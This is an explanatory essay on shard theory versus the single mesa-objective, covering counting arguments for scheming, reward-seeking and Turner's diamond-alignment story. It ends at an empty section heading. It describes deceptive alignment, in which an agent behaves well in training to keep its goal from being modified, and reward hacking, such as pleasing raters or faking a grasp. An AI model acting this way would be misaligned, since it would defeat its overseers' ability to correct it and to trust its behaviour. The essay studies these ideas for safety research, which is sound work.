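# Shard theory and the single mesa-objective as accounts of what trained agents want

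## What a mesa-objective is and why one was expected

Shard theory and mesa-optimization are two accounts of what, if anything, an AI system comes to want when people train it by reward. In the mesa-optimization account, the trained system may pursue one internal goal, its mesa-objective, in every situation. In shard theory, the system has many values, called shards. Each shard is a set of learned influences on the system's decisions, built by similar past rewards and active mainly in situations like those in which the rewards came. The dispute matters for safety because several arguments that training produces dangerous AI by default rest on the premise that the AI consistently pursues one goal.

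In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the door of a maze and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the door is the only red object. The agent becomes very good at reaching it, then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors. It might walk to the blue door, walk just as skilfully to a red object, which researchers would call goal misgeneralization, or wander about and reach nothing. The rewards alone don't determine which it will do, because reaching a door and reaching something red earned the same reward in every training maze.

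Training of this kind is reinforcement learning. The agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward. A neural network holds its policy, the rule for choosing actions from observations. After each batch of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that preceded high reward become more likely. This involves credit assignment, which means identifying the computations that led to the reward and strengthening them. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score.

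The base objective is the reward or loss that training uses to select and change the network. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what people want. A designer who wants an agent to reach exits of any kind, but rewards it only for reaching doors, has failed at outer alignment. Inner alignment means making the network's own goal match the base objective. If the agent heads for red objects, inner alignment has failed, even if the reward was exactly right.

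### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it. Image classifiers generally don't search either.

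SGD is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for parameter settings that score well, and it is called the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best, then the network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below"). Its mesa-objective is the standard it uses to rank its options. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. A mesa-objective also differs from the goal an observer would infer from behaviour, since an observer could assign a goal of that kind to anything, even a brick.

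No programmer writes the mesa-objective down. On the assumption that the network computes the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues relate the two levels as follows:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

θ stands for the network's parameters and π<sub>θ</sub> for the policy they produce. The left-hand equation describes training, which selects the parameters whose policy earns the most reward. The right-hand equation describes the running network, which selects the policy that scores highest on the mesa-objective. Since O<sub>mesa</sub> does not appear in the left-hand equation, training affects it only through behaviour, and any mesa-objective that produces the same behaviour on the training data earns the same reward. Once training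 ends, the base objective has no further influence on what the agent does.

Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could produce a large stock of ready-made responses? The main reason is variety in the task, and Hubinger and colleagues support it with a toy calculation. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. A network that can do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) bits to build, and training spreads the remaining P − f(x) over all N situations. The network can aim all x bits at the one situation in front of it. Each situation therefore gets

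$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the best x is the one that makes this sum largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so it pays to add run-time search until one more bit of it costs N bits of training. Take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With two kinds of situation the best x is 1, which adds almost nothing to the 5,000 bits that tuning supplies anyway. With a hundred kinds the best x is 50, and each situation gets 125 bits where tuning alone would give 100. With a thousand, the whole budget should go into building the searcher, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of 10.

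The model's assumptions favor its conclusion. Real situations overlap, so tuning for one usually helps with others, and the amount of optimization needed to build a searcher may depend on the environment. Hubinger and colleagues admit that several of the assumptions are questionable.

A bias towards simplicity also makes learned search more likely. A general maze-solving algorithm takes much less code than a list of every turn through one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might find the general solver even if it trained on only one maze. Larger networks, and networks with memory, also have more room for search. However, a penalty on computing time favours responses worked out in advance. And because SGD moves in small steps, it may never reach a search algorithm that doesn't improve performance until most of its parts are in place.

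### How the objective can miss

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. The 2019 paper describes three types, mostly using cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something that was correlated with reward during training. A robot that values sweeping dusty floors scatters the dust again in deployment so that it can keep sweeping, and one that values dust in its vacuum cleaner vacuums up the soil in a potted plant. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so it learns a close approximation. In suboptimality alignment, the robot behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist cleans well as long as it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and stops when it learns that it doesn't.

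One reason to expect proxies in particular is that they save work. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more reasoning than simply disliking pain.

A more alarming case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training to keep its goal from being modified. It has a reason to do this if its goal extends beyond the next parameter update, it has a model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are training, which rewards reaching corner A. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once.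 If it goes to A twice and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

### Three separate claims

Readers often run together three claims about trained networks:

- (a) If a network is an optimizer, its objective may differ from the base objective.
- (b) Advanced networks will be optimizers.
- (c) Each of them will have one coherent objective, meaning that its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes.

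Hubinger and colleagues argue for (a) at length but do not assert (b). They expect mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but their conclusion leaves open the possibility that mesa-optimizers are very unlikely to occur. Researchers have since found trained networks that plan internally. Hubinger and colleagues state (c) as an assumption in a footnote. They write that they are worried about optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and they assume that search gives enough structure to expect one. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

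The definition of an optimizer does not imply (c). A network that searched for the nearest door in one kind of maze and for the reddest object in another would count as an optimizer in both.

It is hard to find anyone who holds (c) about the first powerful systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has long said that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all. Some people took this to mean that any practical AI will have a "goal slot", a place in its workings that holds its one objective, and that the difficulty is getting the right objective into it. Soares rejected that reading in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition…”* (2023). By default, Soares expects the first minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate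 goal, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their inner tensions. Soares expects an AI to be oriented around a particular goal only by the time it has become strongly superintelligent, and by then it will not let anyone alter the slot.

So Soares denies (c) for early systems but affirms something like it for late ones, based on an argument about reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own values. Soares accepts a weaker version at every stage. If an AI can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will tend to be reasonable to describe it as more or less pursuing some objective, even if its internals are a mess. This claim is about behaviour and leaves open how many things inside the system produce it.

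### The counting argument

Claim (a) says only that objectives may differ. To get from there to the expectation that they will, people have relied on a counting argument. The version in Hubinger and colleagues goes roughly like this:

1. Training selects a mesa-optimizer by its output on the training data.
2. Where those data do not pin the objective down, many objectives yield the same high-scoring output.
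3. Few of these objectives agree with the base objective everywhere else.
4. So most mesa-optimizers that do well in training are pseudo-aligned.

More informative data do not always determine which objective an agent learns. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. Yet an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so selecting agents by their output cannot separate them.

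Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies the idea to schemers, his term for models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If good performance is a good route to power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, while the non-scheming goals that earn high reward are much more specific. In the strict form of the argument, high-scoring schemers therefore outnumber high-scoring non-schemers, so SGD should be expected, other things equal, to land on a schemer. Carlsmith trusts a "hazy" form more, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is already coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation, so the estimate is conditional on something close to claim (c).

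Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both forms in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They begin with a parody: networks that generalize must implement fairly specific functions, while networks that merely memorize their training data can do anything on new inputs, so there are more memorizers and SGD should produce them. Their numerical example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training problems perfectly. The network generalized even though the share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

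Bad networks are also within SGD's reach, so inaccessibility does not explain why it normally finds good ones. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks were often close in parameter space to the ones that SGD normally finds, yet ordinary SGD did not end up at them and reached 98.5% accuracy on the test data.

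They attribute the failure to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours any of them. Its answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an essay from the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a classic puzzle of Bertrand's: how likely is a random chord of a circle to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random inside the circle.

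Belrose and Pope grant, for the sake of argument, that counting over goals might be legitimate if a goal were a basic component that explained the rest of the system's behaviour, but they doubt that training would build such a component. A general engine that could pursue any goal placed in its goal slot would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and it could not take the shortcuts that a specialized system takes. They think an AI instead learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal.

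Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective would not guarantee coherent pursuit of it. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for N operation plans, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice suits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The planner is searching under an explicit objective, but as N grows, it finds plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plans to prevent lawsuits by blackmailing administrators. The example bears directly on the 2019 footnote because search here is not enough for a coherent objective. It is less reassuring about safety in general, since the patients still get no surgery, and Belrose and Pope concede that a real inner optimizer is unlikely to be this crude.

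### What the defenders count

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, replied in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody wrongly counts functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, instead of the programs that implement them. If a set of points lies on a straight line, a huge number of programs implement that line, because any comments can be added to the shortest one. Counting only functions makes it seem that there is one way to learn the line and endless ways to memorize the points and do anything in between.

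If we treat a network as a program of one megabyte, it has 8 million bits. A lookup table that fills half of it leaves 4 million bits free, which allows 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> variants. A rule that fits in a kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, which allows 2<sup>7,992,000</sup>. The simple rule has far more variants, so this way of counting predicts that networks generalize, as they do.

I think that shows the parody doesn't refute counting arguments in general, but it doesn't settle whether misaligned goals outnumber aligned ones in the corrected count.

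Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting arguments do give evidence of scheming. He treats the counting and simplicity arguments as two forms of the same argument, because a specification that reads "the goal is" followed by arbitrary bits is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness. He argues that training does not remove these arbitrary goals either, because an agent capable of deception can serve any goal by giving the right answers until training is over. Byrnes limits the claim to powerful AI that already has this capability. Where scheming is ruled out for other reasons, he agrees that counting gives negligible evidence, and he grants that deception requires extra computation.

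This is the best reply the argument has received, but it assumes a goal slot. A short specification with a blank at the end describes a mind that keeps its goal in one replaceable place. If the goal consists of many heuristics spread through the network, there is no blank to fill with stray bits, and the saving in length disappears. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion made a similar distinction, saying that there are pretty good arguments for a serious probability of scheming if models have a fixed goal slot, but that the first transformatively useful models may not contain internal goals of that sort.

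Even if a network has a slot for a goal, predicting what fills it requires knowing what training favours. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense SGD selects for it. Hubinger, who measures simplicity by length of code, does not claim to have an airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks. Counting the possible outcomes does not show which ones a process favours, as a comparison in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time.

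"No evidence" is still too strong. Training data do leave the objective open, and someone who knew nothing else about SGD should take that seriously. Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has at most a 0.1% chance of emerging spontaneously needs positive evidence about how SGD generalizes, which they only sketch briefly. Their doubts that a network has a slot for an objective are better supported. Two years earlier, Pope and Alex Turner had already proposed an account of what reward builds in a network without one.

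## What a shard is and how reward is said to build many of them

Pope and Turner set out shard theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), an Alignment Forum essay about how people come to have values. It defines values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. In the essay's example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to hang out with the friend or to tell a joke. Over time these influences add up to a friendship shard.

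The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. Most of its circuits start out more or less random and learn what they do during a person's life. The brain does self-supervised learning: it keeps predicting its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. It also does reinforcement learning, driven by crude reward circuits that the genes specify, such as one that responds to the taste of sugar. Neural networks can also start out random, learn by prediction and learn from reward, so Pope and Turner expect the theory to carry over to AI.

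### From a reflex to a bid

Shard theory's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. At first the baby's movements are close to random. When one of them happens to bring juice to its mouth, the sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever in the brain helped produce the movement. The result is a reflex to grab a pouch if one is in front of the baby.

Meanwhile, self-supervised learning builds a world model. Once the baby can represent a juice pouch that it can't see, rewards can strengthen rules that use this representation, such as turning around when the juice is behind the baby. The influence now depends on the baby's concept of juice rather than on a particular pattern in its field of vision. Later the baby begins to make crude plans by imagining an action or two and their results. Rewards then strengthen its tendency to carry out plans that, according to its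 world model, end in juice.

By this time the baby also has shards for playing with toys and being near adults, and it can carry out only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner describe shards' influence on the choice as bidding. An active juice-shard affects the baby's thinking in ways that made plans leading to juice more likely in the past. For example, if remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to get some, rewards will have strengthened the habit of remembering it at such moments. Because the shard doesn't calculate its bids, a trick that the baby has never tried is no more likely to appear than any other random action, however well it would work.

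A subagent is a smaller agent inside the larger one, with its own beliefs and plans. A shard differs mainly in that, by default, it does no planning of its own. Shards influence a planner that they share, and many are inactive most of the time. The theory's proponents guess that the most advanced shards also share one world model. One reason to doubt this is that people remember different things when they are upset than when they are happy, so different shards may draw on partly different pictures of the world.

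The heuristics in a shard belong together because the same kind of reward built all of them and they tend to steer towards the same thing. Many of them refer to a concept in the baby's world model, so they can also work together in a situation the baby has never met. A baby with a developed juice-shard might look for a way to open a cupboard with juice inside, while one with only the grabbing reflex would do nothing.

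### Why reward need not become the goal

The baby in the example ends up wanting juice rather than the reward that juice produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training usually does not produce reward optimizers, which are agents that would choose reward without the task over the task without reward.

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and the first bite triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", none of which is about reward. If you had instead gone because you were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought and move you towards being a reward optimizer.

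Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Eventually the AI learns what the button does. If the AI pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its history has made it want to do so. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because an agent addicted to the button would stop clearing up. Turner thinks people usually avoid becoming addicts for a similar reason.

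Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who want many other things. More importantly, selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. Turner adds that reward itself is only one of the things that training selects for equally.

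A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates this. An agent decides whether to approach an object. One cue, x<sub>1</sub>, is 1 if the object is a door, and another, x<sub>2</sub>, is 1 if it is red. Otherwise they are 0. The probability of an approach is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.50. After an approach that earns reward R, a simple policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE changes each weight by

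$$\Delta w_i = \alpha R\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i} = \alpha R\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

where α is the learning rate, here 0.5. During training the two cues always appear together. One approach with a reward of 1 adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 to each weight. The probability of approaching a red door rises to 0.62, and the probability of approaching an object with only one of the cues rises to 0.56.

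The agent has learned both correlates of reward equally well because nothing in the update distinguishes them. The reward only multiplies the size of the step. The example contains no world model or planning, so it can't show that a network acquires anything worth calling a value.

The calculation also shows why Turner had to correct the essay, which originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In the example, both cues had a weight of 0, so neither influenced the first approach, and the reward then gave them influence. In November 2022 Turner conceded that the original description is not true of policy gradients in general, and now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

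The arithmetic supports the opposing view equally well. If a third input represented the agent's expectation of reward and was active on the same occasions, its weight would also rise by 0.25. So Turner's conclusion depends on what the agent already represents when the rewards arrive. An agent that learns about trash long before it learns about reward will have strong trash-related computations by the time it could think about the button.

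In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradients. These methods, which include the widely used PPO, adjust the policy directly, without a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process tends towards AIXI. Some theorems do guarantee that a learner converges on the policy with the most reward, but they require such thorough exploration that no real agent could survive it, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

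### The dispute over priority

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, commented on *Reward is not the optimization target* that the paper already contained the essay's basic point. Turner replied that the paper consistently treats reward as an objective, whereas reward is a schedule of updates and not the kind of thing that expresses a goal. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology, and answered that the paper's account of deceptive alignment would make no sense unless reward worked by reinforcing what is already in the network. Hubinger added that the paper had been very explicit that nobody knows how to make an agent optimize a specified reward. Turner still doubted that people had absorbed the point, and reported that a senior researcher had recently made the mistake the essay describes in a private exchange.

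Van Merwijk is right that the 2019 paper separates the trained agent's objective from the reward. But the paper leaves open what the objective will be, whereas Turner predicts that reward will probably not be the main thing the agent cares about. That prediction was new, and it drew the most serious objections.

### Whether training favours reward after all

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. The two policies do equally well only if reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better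 by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

Lawrence Chan, who wrote a critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, makes a related argument about the breadth of training. As developers train AI on more kinds of task, fewer features other than reward itself correlate with reward in all of them, and training should weed out agents that pursue the features that correlate only in some. Turner allows for something similar in his essay. If an agent both solves mazes and writes sonnets, every task could strengthen its thinking about reward, while only some tasks would strengthen its specialized thinking about mazes or about sonnets.

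Training weeds out a mistaken value only if acting on it loses reward, as the two-cue example shows. Suppose that after the first lesson the agent meets a red object that isn't a door. If approaching it earns a reward of 0, the update is also 0 and the weight on red stays at 0.25. If approaching it earns a reward of −1, the weight drops by about 0.22, to almost nothing. In broad training many mistaken values will lose reward, because pursuing things like red objects takes time away from the task, but a value that rarely interferes with the task could last.

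Turner replies to Chan that one can't tell what selection will produce without knowing what variations it has to work with. Wolves with sniper rifles would be extremely fit, but no series of mutations leads to them. Similarly, a game-playing AI might be able to earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 exact moves, but training will never reward it for using the glitch if it never stumbles on those moves. Agents often fall short of the maximum reward even on the tasks they trained on, so knowing that an agent was selected for reward helps predict its behavior less than it seems to. This is a good answer where high reward is hard to find, but it is weaker against Finnveden's example, where the agent constantly comes across small advantages from pleasing the rater.

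Byrnes suggested another way for values other than reward to survive. A capable agent that already cares about its task can see that certain experiences would change what it wants and deliberately leave them unexplored, much as people who have never tried cocaine decide not to start. Jacob Cannell, another participant, doubted that an agent that plans with a learned model would do this. If it can predict how a reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, and Cannell expected it to seek that reward. They disagree because Cannell's agent scores its plans by predicted reward, whereas the agent that Byrnes and Turner have in mind scores them by values it has already learned.

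Turner still does not rule out that agents will care about reward. In the exchange with Chan, Turner gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Turner also concedes in the essay that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

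The estimates are old and were based on agents that learn about the world and about reward together. Developers now usually apply reinforcement learning to language models already pretrained on a lot of text about reward and training. Turner wrote in 2022 that this kind of pretraining changes the computations an agent starts with, in ways the essay had not analysed. This is a large gap, because the argument depends on task-related thoughts coming first. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later clarified that the essay shows only that reward-seeking isn't true by definition, and that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

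### Byrnes on planning and innate drives

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a trained agent can end up caring about something other than reward, but he would say it "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, whereas Turner says it won't. Reinforcement learning covers so many algorithms that Byrnes is reluctant to generalize about all of them. He focuses mostly on model-based agents, which use a learned world model to think through possible plans, because he believes the human brain works this way and future AI may too.

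Byrnes also gives a more detailed account of what is innate. Chan had said that Byrnes's view, unlike shard theory, treats complex drives such as disgust as innate. Byrnes replied that the facial expression of disgust and the feeling that goes with it are innate, but the concept is learned and differs between cultures. People also learn most of what disgusts them, although some tastes and smells set off the reaction directly. This puts Byrnes closer to the shard theorists than Chan suggested, since both hold that simple innate circuits train a much larger learned system.

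They differ more over what this means for alignment. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes uses outer alignment in the usual sense but adapts inner alignment to agents that plan, so that it means the agent's learned estimate of how good a plan is agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. He thinks failures of both kinds are real problems, although the distinction partly breaks down if the reward depends on the AI's thoughts as well as its behaviour.

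Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) rejects dividing alignment into inner and outer problems. On Turner's view, human values are themselves failures of inner alignment, because people care about their friends and not about the firing of their reward circuits. Insisting on a perfect reward and an agent that perfectly adopts it therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner would instead look for rewards that build good values, whether or not the agent ends up wanting what the rewards measure.

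That plan requires developers to have considerable control over which values form. Pope and Belrose argued in 2023 that they do, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that a person can lie in bed, stare into space and figure out something important about string theory. If an AI can do the same, controlling what it sees and hears gives developers much less control over what it becomes. Byrnes also pointed out that people can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to remove every secret desire, and how we know that it isn't removing some. That is a fair question about people, but it doesn't show that developers have as much control over AI as Pope and Belrose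 claimed.

By the time he wrote *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes had become more pessimistic than most researchers who work on language models. He argues there that future AI will be a different type from today's and, without a conceptual breakthrough, will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. So someone can accept that values develop from rewards but differ from them, and still expect the values to be terrible.

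The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that the high heritability of many human values contradicts shard theory's assumption that the brain learns them from scratch. Answering a similar objection, the theory's defenders compared values to mathematical ability, which is also heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded it. They argued that genes may affect how a brain region learns, or how it is first wired up, without specifying what it learns.

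### Can one predict which shards will form?

Shard theory would help developers build AI only if it let them predict which rewards produce which values. Its proponents believe developers can do this and then design training to produce the values they want. They also believe the order of an agent's experiences matters a great deal, because early shards affect what the agent does next and therefore what it gets rewarded for.

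Chan finds these two beliefs hard to combine. He trained four small networks to do a type of addition, varying only the random starting point. Such networks solve the problem by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Three of the four used four main frequencies and the other used three, while an earlier network had used five. These are differences in frequencies, not values, and they may not affect behaviour. But if chance affects how a small network adds, it may well affect which values a large one learns, and a planned sequence of rewards would then not be enough to determine those values.

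Chan's other complaint is that "shard" has no working definition. Describing a shard in terms of past rewards explains where it comes from, but gives no procedure for finding one in a trained network or telling where one ends and another begins. The theory also doesn't specify what a bid consists of, how the planner works, or how much weight each shard gets when bids conflict.

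## Whether many shards turn into one objective

Even if reward builds many shards, an agent might not keep them as separate influences. Shard theory's most detailed story about a trained AI ends with an agent that has a single utility function. The function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. That story, Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), describes how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. Training succeeds in this story even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it cares about diamonds and not about something that merely went along with them in training.

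The network first learns to predict a large dataset in which diamonds come up more than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After that, it gets a positive reward for approaching a diamond and a negative one for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects the updates to tie approaching to the concept of a diamond, because the network already has that concept and it separates rewarded approaches from penalized ones. At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training, so it can't be faking.

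The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning at chess and solving real mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. Chess may build a chess shard, but every task strengthens the diamond shard. The trainers also offer gambles, where they penalize the agent for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. The agent learns to choose the option with the larger expected number of diamonds.

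By the end, the agent has shards for diamonds, power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. The diamond shard has parts, such as one for acquiring diamonds and one for looking at them. Once the agent understands itself well enough to predict which shards will be active when, it can see that they interfere with each other. For example, it might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It would do better by both standards if it acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to stop such conflicts. Turner calls this a "values handshake", and it leaves the agent with "a reflectively stable, globally activated utility function", one that applies in every situation and that the agent would not choose to change.

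Shard theory allows for an advanced agent with one coherent objective, but Turner expects that objective to be a compromise among the stronger shards. The AI in his story makes a great many diamonds without maximizing their number, and he thinks it would be extremely hard to train an agent to pursue only a single familiar quantity. Like Turner, Soares expects coherence only late in an AI's development, so the two disagree mainly about whether training can control what the final objective contains.

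### Mistakes in the rewards

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that most pieces of the story were basically right but that it had a fatal flaw, because it assumed the trainers would always reward the right things. His argument runs as follows:

1. People make systematic mistakes when they hand out rewards. For instance, they will sometimes reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake.
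2. The AI can learn a simple pattern in these mistakes without understanding the whole process that produces the rewards. "Looks like a diamond to people" may be as natural a concept as "diamond", since jewellers use real diamonds and good fakes in similar ways.
3. A shard for things that look like diamonds fits the rewards better than a shard for diamonds, so training strengthens it more.
4. When the two later conflict, the stronger one wins.

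Wentworth mentions a similar real case, in which an AI trained on human feedback learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper seemed to be grabbing the ball.

The third step depends on how quickly a shard gains weight as it fits more rewards. Wentworth suggested that the growth is typically exponential. Suppose shard A, for diamonds, fits 95 of 100 rewards, and shard B, for things that look like diamonds, fits all 100. If each fit doubles a shard's weight, B has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the weight of A, or 97% of the total. If weight is instead proportional to the number of fits, B has 51%.

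Turner thought exponential growth would probably break his proposal even if the trainers made no mistakes, because very few shards would control most decisions, but he saw no reason to expect such growth. Wentworth conceded that exponential growth wasn't obvious and said his argument didn't depend on it much. Training might go on for so long that only shards that fit the rewards perfectly survive, or the strongest shard might determine every decision by itself. Shards that tend to agree can also control behaviour together. If three shards like B respond to the look of a diamond in slightly different ways, together they hold 76% of the weight even when weight is only proportional to fits.

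Pope expected the agent to develop a huge collection of shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is, rather than a distorted shard that replaces the diamond shard. Such an agent might prefer nicely cut, shiny diamonds to giant slabs of pure diamond. Wentworth asked why a collection would help. If the shards vote, similar ones can still outvote the rest. If each has a veto, they have to be intelligent enough to bargain, and at least one has to want exactly what people intended. Otherwise, there are probably actions that satisfy every shard but that no person wanted, because conditions that make one proxy fail tend to make others fail too.

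Turner's answer is that values direct an agent's search for plans, so they don't have to be robust to it. For example, a quirk in an agent's diamond circuit might make it respond very strongly to plans that create diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. An agent that searched for whatever activated the circuit most would find those plans, but an agent that wants diamonds can predict that looking for them won't lead to diamonds, so it has no reason to look. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard and the other about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work, so only the second has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

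This protects the agent only from mistakes by its own standards. If it has learned to value how diamonds look, filling a warehouse with perfect fakes isn't a mistake by those standards, and more thought won't change that. Turner accepts that the agent's values may differ from ours but doubts that every difference is dangerous, since one person can like coffee and another not without the two becoming bitter enemies. Wentworth replied that a taste for coffee rarely causes conflict because people who have it want to drink coffee and don't particularly want to fill the universe with it. He also argued that a search guided by thousands of shards can still amount to maximizing one approximate value function, and that human values may not survive the loss of even one part. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that removing boredom alone would lead to a dystopia.

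Turner still thought having more shards was good, because the more interests are represented in a bargain, the more likely it is that some of them are aligned with ours. He would also much rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it, so he values partial success highly. But the argument for more shards assumes that they go wrong independently. If each of ten shards independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. If they all learned from the same mistaken rewards, that chance could be as low as 10%. Wentworth's claim that proxies fail together is therefore the more important part of his objection, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about how strongly these failures are correlated.

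### Which value comes first

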